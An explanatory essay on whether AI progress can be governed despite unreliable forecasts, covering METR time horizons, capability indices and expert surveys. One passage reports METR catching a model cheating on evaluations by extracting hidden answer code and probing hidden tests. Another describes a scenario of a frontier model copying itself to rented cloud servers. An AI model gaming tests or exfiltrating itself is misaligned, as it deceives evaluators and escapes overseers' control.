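# Can AI progress be governed if nobody can forecast it?

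## The claim that AI is too unpredictable and too fast to govern

AI governance is the attempt to shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how people use it, through laws, treaties, technical standards and company rules. Some people doubt that it can work at all. They argue that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or what it will be able to do next, and that the companies and countries competing over it will not hold back long enough for anyone to find out. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, voiced a version of this worry in GZERO Media's *AI is moving too fast for the world to keep up* (2026), warning that an unchecked race between the United States and China would lead to catastrophe.

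### Frontier models, training and timelines

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The group changes quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that within ten days in November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google completed its Gemini 4 family. The Hindi-language Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models from those three companies and Meta between January and 18 November. The count includes light, cheap variants, so it is better evidence of how active the companies are than of growing ability.

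Developers make such a model by training it. A program feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the model predicts the data better. Later stages reward it for useful answers. Training takes computing power, or compute. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) reports that training compute grew on average four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, it doubled every five to six months.

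More compute predictably lowers a model's training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. The loss follows a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor shrinks it by a roughly fixed proportion, and engineers can estimate a model's loss before building it. It is much harder to predict what the model will be able to do. Researchers mostly find out afterwards by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to "resist AIs for several years at least", but OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, solved over 25 per cent of them, compared with 2 per cent for earlier models.

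Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, because the top scores reach the maximum and no longer distinguish one model from another. One alternative is to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known series of these measurements.

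A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect, and it is best given as a probability distribution rather than a single date. The forecast depends heavily on the level chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and fact-checking, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition, so two people who disagree about whether it is near may be predicting different events.

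### The argument in numbered premises

1. Nobody can reliably forecast the rate and direction of AI progress: how fast AI abilities grow, and which abilities and behaviours appear next.
2. What nobody can forecast, nobody can govern.
3. No current world order can slow AI until understanding catches up.

Therefore nobody can govern AI progress.

"World order" here means the current arrangement of rival sovereign states and the companies within them, where no authority can bind them all. "Slowing" means deliberately reducing the rate at which frontier models become more capable, without restricting the use of existing models.

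Premises 1 and 2 already yield the conclusion. If governing requires forecasting, and nobody can forecast AI, then nobody can govern AI, whatever Washington and Beijing agree on. The job of premise 3 is to block a reply. Someone who grants the first two premises might answer that the ignorance is temporary: slow the frontier down, let researchers study the models they have, and forecasts will improve until governing becomes possible. If nobody can slow AI, that way out closes. (If somebody can, it opens only part of the way, since it remains to show that waiting would make the forecasts better.)

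Forecasting AI and slowing it are logically separate problems, so even complete success at one would not show that the other is possible. A chemist who heats an unfamiliar mixture may not know what will form but can still turn off the burner, and astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without being able to stop it. In practice the two problems are connected, because the pace of AI depends partly on what governments and companies decide, so forecasting AI also requires forecasting politics.

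Defenders of premise 1 state it openly. Kolt and colleagues write that "neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict the capabilities of AI systems". Premise 2 is more often an unstated assumption. Gettel (2026) comes close to stating it in *Forecasting Factors That Will Either Hinder Or Accelerate AI Progress*. He writes that effective AI governance requires understanding what hinders or speeds up AI, and that this understanding is valuable because it yields an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

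Governments plan in a similar way. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, call the usual method "predict-then-act": officials rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the ones at the top. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge rarer than once in 100,000 years. The method has failed before. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. This is a good reason to distrust plans built around one forecast, but it does not by itself show that officials would do better without forecasts.

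Premise 3 has many defenders, some of them inside the industry. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* recounts how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described a race in which even worried developers fear slowing down because rivals could pull ahead. The columnist Chebaro, in *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, calls the industry "too big to slow down" and adds that one country's slowdown is another's chance to catch up. The legal record so far gives them some support. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported on 30 November that US AI legislation had largely stalled, though he thought this could change once Democrats take control of Congress in January.

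### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and most later writers start from that distinction. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with house fires. An insurer can't tell which house will burn, but it can estimate how many will and set its premiums accordingly. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the distribution, usually because the situation is too unlike any other to be grouped with similar cases. The arrival of AGI looks like uncertainty in this sense, because there are no earlier arrivals from which to compute a frequency.

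Knight observed that people facing a unique case still put a number on their opinion, and regard it as they would any other probability. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, gives such a number in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, but says he claims no precision for the figure, which reflects how many basic disputes remain open.

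Knight also listed "control of the future" and "increased power of prediction" as separate ways of coping with uncertainty, which suggests, against premise 2, that some control is possible without prediction. But he called the two closely interrelated, since the main practical use of knowledge is control, so a defender of premise 2 can also cite him.

Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

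- the right model of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
- the probabilities to put on the key variables;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

AI meets all of these conditions. On the model, the blogger Scott Alexander says in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten) that he does not know how fast recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) will go, and doubts that anyone else does. On probabilities, Mengesha and colleagues observe that expert timelines differ by orders of magnitude. On values, Sarma and colleagues point out that an official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently.

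Lempert and colleagues respond by asking which actions today would serve long-term interests across many possible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring. They look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures even if it may not be the best in any of them. RAND, where they worked, has kept this approach. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* attributes overconfidence among experts to predict-then-act methods.

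If that approach works, premise 2 is false as it stands. But the approach still requires some foresight. Lempert and colleagues want the set of imagined futures to be wide enough that one of them roughly matches what happens. If none does, having imagined thousands of them doesn't protect the planner.

### What "govern" and "reliably" could mean

"Governing AI" covers at least three activities, and the argument does not threaten them equally.

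Steering development means influencing which abilities and designs companies pursue. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes steering on a large scale, by closing off AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. Premise 1 poses the greatest problem for steering, because a government needs some idea of which abilities a given line of research will produce.

Limiting harm means restricting dangerous uses, building defences and preparing to respond when something goes wrong. This requires much less forecasting. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased frontier model copying itself onto rented cloud computers. Policymakers can ask who would detect this today, which agency would take charge and what legal powers it would need, without knowing how likely the event is or when it might happen. Fast progress shortens the time to find answers, but premise 3 is otherwise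 irrelevant.

If governing AI instead just means slowing it, premise 3 is enough to establish the conclusion, and forecasts hardly matter. Slowing is also different from stopping. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a halt or a pause both hard to achieve and undesirable, but wants companies to slow to a pace at which they can proceed safely, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Proof that rival states will never agree to slow AI would therefore be important to the question of slowing it, but would have very little bearing on whether a legislature can ban a particular use of AI.

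"Reliably" is just as ambiguous. On the strictest reading, a reliable forecast is one that is right to the year. The physicist Leo Szilard helped warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready for testing in six years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, uses his case to argue that people can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive. On this reading, premise 1 is almost certainly true but not very interesting, because Szilard's warning was useful even without a date.

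A looser reading asks for calibration, meaning that about 70 per cent of the events a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues say the field of AGI forecasting does not have them. It is therefore unknown whether AGI timelines are well or badly calibrated.

On the loosest reading, a forecast only has to be good enough to choose a policy. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* that otherwise occurs with probability *p*. The precaution is worth its cost, on average, when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Forecasters who disagree about *p* can therefore agree on what to do if all their estimates fall on the same side of *C*/*L*. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) cites AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per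 cent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. Irving's figure is about 50 per cent. A precaution worth taking at 10 per cent is also worth taking at 50, so they could agree on it. They would disagree about a precaution worth taking only above 30 per cent, and the choice would then depend on the quality of the forecast.

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a probability alone whether a given action would change it. Even so, a forecast can help without being right about the date. AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in that year, calls its own task impossible but compares the value of attempting it to that of military war games over Taiwan.

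The argument works only if "reliably" means the same thing in both premises. Premise 1 is easiest to defend if the word means accurate to the year, but then premise 2 is hard to believe, because governments often act on dangers they can't date. Premise 2 is plausible if "reliably" means well enough to choose a policy, but premise 1 is then no longer obvious and has to be argued separately for each policy.

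### More than two camps

The premises are logically separate, so people who agree on one often disagree on the next. Kolt and colleagues think nobody can reliably predict AI's abilities and conclude that regulators should act early, because if they wait for clarity it may be too late to intervene. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likewise rejects relying on any single forecast and calls for rules that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that nobody knows when dangerous AI will come, and that people must act despite that uncertainty or they will not act at all. Irving agrees that the big disputes will stay open too long. He wants a pause now, so he must also think one is achievable. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* discusses the "radical uncertainty" of the economist Tyler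 Cowen, who distrusts confident judgements from both optimists and pessimists.

Others do forecast AI progress. Gettel also assumes that governance needs an arrival estimate, and tries to help supply one. AI Futures, a forecasting group, uses METR's time horizons to project when coding will be automated, and revises its dates as new models appear. Alexander extrapolates the same trend but does not forecast how self-improvement would change it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two. He says developers should probably slow down now, until security and governance are ready.

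In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the size of the risk from AI depends on what builders and societies choose, not on chance. Aguirre also treats how far to go, and in what direction, as humanity's decision. The Korea Times piece sees an opening in cooperation between the United States and China, which by its figures hold about 75 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Sandeep Kumar Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, does not expect rival states to slow down on their own, but he told Mint (2026) that governments should still regulate the military use of AI and set up inspections of frontier systems. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* grants that change may come far faster than human institutions are built for, and takes this as a reason to start preparing them in advance.

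## How well the rate of progress can be extrapolated

Premise 1 covers both the rate and the direction of AI progress. The rate is easier to test, because researchers have measured it for several years and anyone can check whether the measurements follow a line. Many forecasters start from METR's time horizons, so their forecasts depend on how METR estimates them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

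METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who finished it. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

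Each model then attempted each task about eight times, inside a program that let it run code and use other tools, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Models pass most short tasks and fail most long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

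A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks much faster than people would. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task near its horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which tracks current values, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

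Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, which on such a scale means exponential growth. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. The slope of the line gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

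Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. If they picked tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would come out too long, but the slope would change little. In a January note on the method's limitations (METR 2026), one of the paper's main authors adds that the trend is the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. He would not say whether the true value for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, was three and a half hours or six and a half.

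### One trend, several doubling times

The doubling time in METR's data varies with the years measured, whereas a constant rate of growth would give about the same figure for any period. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. It found a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. In November, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gave a doubling time of four months.

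The long window contains the most models, so a single odd result changes its trend least, but it gives weight to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are poor guides to how companies build models now. The short window reflects current methods but has very few data points. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and early 2025, and said they had little confidence in a trend based on those alone. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89.

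A statistical quirk may account for some of the apparent speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that, for tasks of between two and 30 minutes, how long a task takes a human barely predicts how hard it is for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed this easier range in the same years that the shorter windows cover. The quirk can't explain the growth since then, which took METR's estimate for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, to about 12 hours by February 2026.

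Suppose an official in February 2026 wanted to project the horizon two years ahead. If the starting horizon is 12 hours, the projected horizon is 12 × 2^(730/*D*) hours, where *D* is the doubling time in days. A working month is 167 hours, the figure Kwa and colleagues use.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2028 | Working months | Horizon passes one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
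| 196 days (since 2019) | 3.6-fold | about 160 hours | 1 | early 2028 |
| 4 months (later readings) | 8-fold | about 770 hours | 5 | May 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17-fold | about 3,500 hours | 21 | January 2027 |

All three rows extrapolate the same trend. In the first row, a model in 2028 has an even chance of completing a project that would take one specialist a month, while in the last row the project would take nearly two years. An official might reasonably respond to the first forecast with rules about how firms supervise AI on parts of a job, and to the last with rules about AI that runs whole projects. The starting value matters far less than the doubling time. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of six hours rather than 12, every date in the table would be one doubling time later, or between three and six and a half months.

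The projected horizons for February 2028 differ by a factor of 22, but the dates at which the horizon passes one month are only about 13 months apart. If growth stays exponential, every row supports the same decision about whether to prepare for month-long tasks before 2030. The projections are almost no help in specifying what a model will be able to do on a given day.

The trend has already had one small test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. At the 207-day doubling time, the best model a year later should have reached about three and a half hours. Kwa and colleagues also fitted 2024 models separately and got a doubling time of 143 days, which would have given about six hours. METR measured 12 hours. Both extrapolations were too low, though the 2024 fit came closer despite using fewer data points.

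### Where the measurements run out

The 12-hour figure is itself uncertain because METR has few tasks long enough to test current models. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, twice as many as before, but people had been timed completing only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates. *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage in 2025, when frontier models had horizons of one to four hours and METR had just 14 tasks in that range. With so few tasks, a handful of results can change a model's estimated horizon substantially.

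METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how far. In March the organisation corrected an error in its curve fitting. A penalty term had been making every curve slightly too shallow, which stretched the horizons of the strongest models, and removing it cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public reduced it to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because Opus 4.6 did very well on a few public tasks about machine-learning research. (Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.)

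When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better. A logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so occasional failures on trivial tasks force it to slope gently. It then stays high for long tasks, where there are hardly any data to constrain it. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply, and it crosses 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

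The same slope determines how much shorter tasks must be for a model to complete them reliably rather than half the time. By METR's formula, the 80 per cent horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon when *β* is 1 and a tenth when *β* is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent ones. For Opus 4.6, METR's March figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, against 12 hours at 50 per cent. The true gap may be narrower, because METR thinks its method probably understates the 80 per cent values and that noise in the estimated task lengths probably inflates the best models' 50 per cent values. Even 80 per cent is too low for many jobs. In a January note, METR says that some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98 per cent success rate, and that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take around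 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

By the middle of the year the trouble was no longer just a shortage of tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. METR got three different horizons depending on how it counted such attempts:

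- about 11.3 hours if they were failures, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- about 71 hours if it discarded them, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if they were successes.

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of how to score cheating changes the estimate by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress.

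Since May, METR's tracker has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. These should extend the range of reliable measurement, but at a four-month doubling time, even tasks eight times as long would be enough for only another year.

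### A steadier index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. When one benchmark becomes too easy to separate the best models, harder ones still can. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that gives better-justified estimates of the uncertainty in each score.

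The index has risen steadily apart from one change of pace, which Epoch's analysis *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024. After that, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. This also suggests that the 2024 change of pace in METR's series was probably real, because a flat stretch in METR's task difficulties or an unlucky choice of long tasks would not affect Epoch's index, which is based on many other benchmarks.

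The two measures also roughly convert into each other. Naam, a technology writer, reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on Epoch's index corresponded to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. At the pace before April 2024, it would double every seven or eight months. Both figures match METR's, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured.

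The index's units mean little to a policymaker. An analyst can project a gain of another 30 points by 2028, but no one can tell from that number alone what a model with those points could do. Converting points into hours of work brings back all the difficulties of using hours.

It is also unclear whether the rate of progress is still constant. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, above the level predicted by the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. METR examined the company's internal data this autumn and estimated that its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public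 models alone would not show whether the rate has changed in this way, because, as the blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, their scores could also reflect one large jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Outside forecasters are therefore extrapolating from data months older than what the companies can see.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

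Naam's main complaint is that, unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. From figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models reach 80 per cent success only on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the models' favour) and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend through Epoch's index gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

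Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled contractors who were new to each piece of code. Kwa and colleagues found that on METR's own software, such contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a two-hour task on METR's scale may take a maintainer ten minutes.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay things by about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because reliable performance on real work improves much more slowly than the benchmark trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allows a rough check. It estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

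Putting those four percentages into METR's formula, with each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to METR's pace. The 80 per cent horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. Four numbers are not much to fit two curves to, and the 80 per cent values are far below the shortest tasks in the data. Still, the calculation suggests how Naam and the people he criticises can both have reasonable arguments. Agents got much better at hard tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work fits this pattern, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

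Other kinds of work are even further from the trend line. In its January note, METR put time horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software, though it has found similar exponential growth across domains. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. An official who assumes that a 12-hour horizon applies to office work in general will expect far too much.

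### Whether to trust the line

Defenders of extrapolation can accept nearly all of this. Horizons grew from two seconds to 12 hours, more than 20,000-fold, so a twofold error in any one measurement is small by comparison. Kwa and colleagues calculated that even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, the trend would still lead to AI that can do many tasks of days or weeks within a decade. A tenfold error equals a little over three doublings, which take less than two years at the slowest rate in the table. They also found that the trend from 2023 to 2025, without the very short tasks, agreed with the longer trend since 2019.

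The alternatives to trend lines have not obviously done better. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts of software abilities made only the month before already felt much too conservative. When METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol gave no usable answer, METR relied partly on "the long-term trend in AI capabilities" and partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was probably sensible, but an evaluator who uses the trend to interpret an ambiguous result can't also use that result to check whether the trend has broken.

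Trends do break, and one example is how well models solve problems without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers predicted that the time horizon for such problems could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's September 2026 model at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the maximum score on the tests, but even its lower bound of eight minutes exceeds the seven minutes forecast for 2028.

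*METR time horizons now 10x/year* argues that growth in time horizons will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, because companies have been rapidly raising the share of their compute that goes to reinforcement learning and can't keep doing so once that share is large. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Growth in the supply of chips has not slowed yet. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kwa and colleagues expected that limits on compute could slow the trend and that AI's help with AI research could speed it up.

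Past time horizons can't show whether growth will level off or accelerate. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of levelling off. It notes that a curve that later flattens looks just like an exponential early on, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. Accelerating growth is equally hard to estimate. According to METR's January note, changing one poorly known parameter in AI Futures' model, the rate at which successive doublings get easier, can move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

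A change in the rate of progress takes time to recognise, even after it has happened. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was plainly better. The same noise hid the change of pace in 2024. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3, released in April 2025, lay above the long-run trend line, but said only that growth may have sped up. METR had firmer evidence in January 2026, after almost two years of faster growth. Anyone who plans using the trend line should expect the next change of pace to look like noise for about a year.

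## How well experts have forecast AI dates and milestones

Forecasters can extend a trend line, but they can also ask experts, who may know about things the trend leaves out, such as a coming chip shortage or a new training method. Since 2016, researchers have asked thousands of experts when AI will reach various milestones, and enough time has passed to check some of the answers.

### How to score a forecast

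If someone gives an event a 10 per cent chance and it happens, the forecast may have been bad, or this may have been the one time in ten. Judging forecasters therefore takes many forecasts. A good record is both calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as forecast, and sharp, meaning that the probabilities are close to 0 or 100 per cent. For example, where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

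The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question, it is (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 10 per cent forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning averages 0.21. A forecaster who says 90 per cent before every wet day and 10 per cent before every dry one averages 0.01.

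Exaggerating doesn't improve a forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better. If an event has a 10 per cent chance, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.09 on average, and a forecast of zero scores 0.10.

Crowds of forecasters do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowd expected, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. But accuracy falls with distance, and most of what people want to know about AI lies much further ahead than these questions usually look. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters, the people with the best records in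 forecasting competitions, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, an impressive lead but one of only eight months.

### What AI researchers expect

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied the record of past AI predictions. In Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction*, Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University cites research from that year which found that AI experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. Any such comparison was bound to be lopsided, because human-level AI had not arrived, so a predicted date could be proved wrong but not yet right.

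AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning people who have published at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of the four rounds. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 per cent chance of each event.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
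|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In both cases the machines must do the work better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date in the last column should never be later than the date in the column before it. In the latest survey it is 56 years later. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording may contribute. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) conceded that the headline date was biased because it left out the answers about occupations.

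The way survey answers are analysed also affects the forecast dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, both of which require judgement. The sample is another weakness. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round and that about 10 per cent replied. Staff at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results came out in September 2026.

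Nobody can score these dates yet, but surveys have moved them earlier when, without other news, they should have moved later. Each year that an event fails to happen rules out the earliest part of a forecaster's distribution, which pushes the median back. Yet the 50 per cent date for machines doing every task was 45 years away in 2016 and only 18 years away in December 2024, eight years later. Different people answered each round, so the surveys don't show individuals changing their minds. But *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts a similar shift among forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. Their date for the first truly general AI fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Repeated revisions in one direction suggest that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress.

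The revisions have since become more mixed. Metaculus's median for "weakly general AI", a less demanding milestone, moved later between 2025 and 2026. AI Futures, the group behind AI 2027, also lengthened its timelines during 2025.

### Forecasts that have come due

The best test of expert forecasts so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks the forecasts on the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

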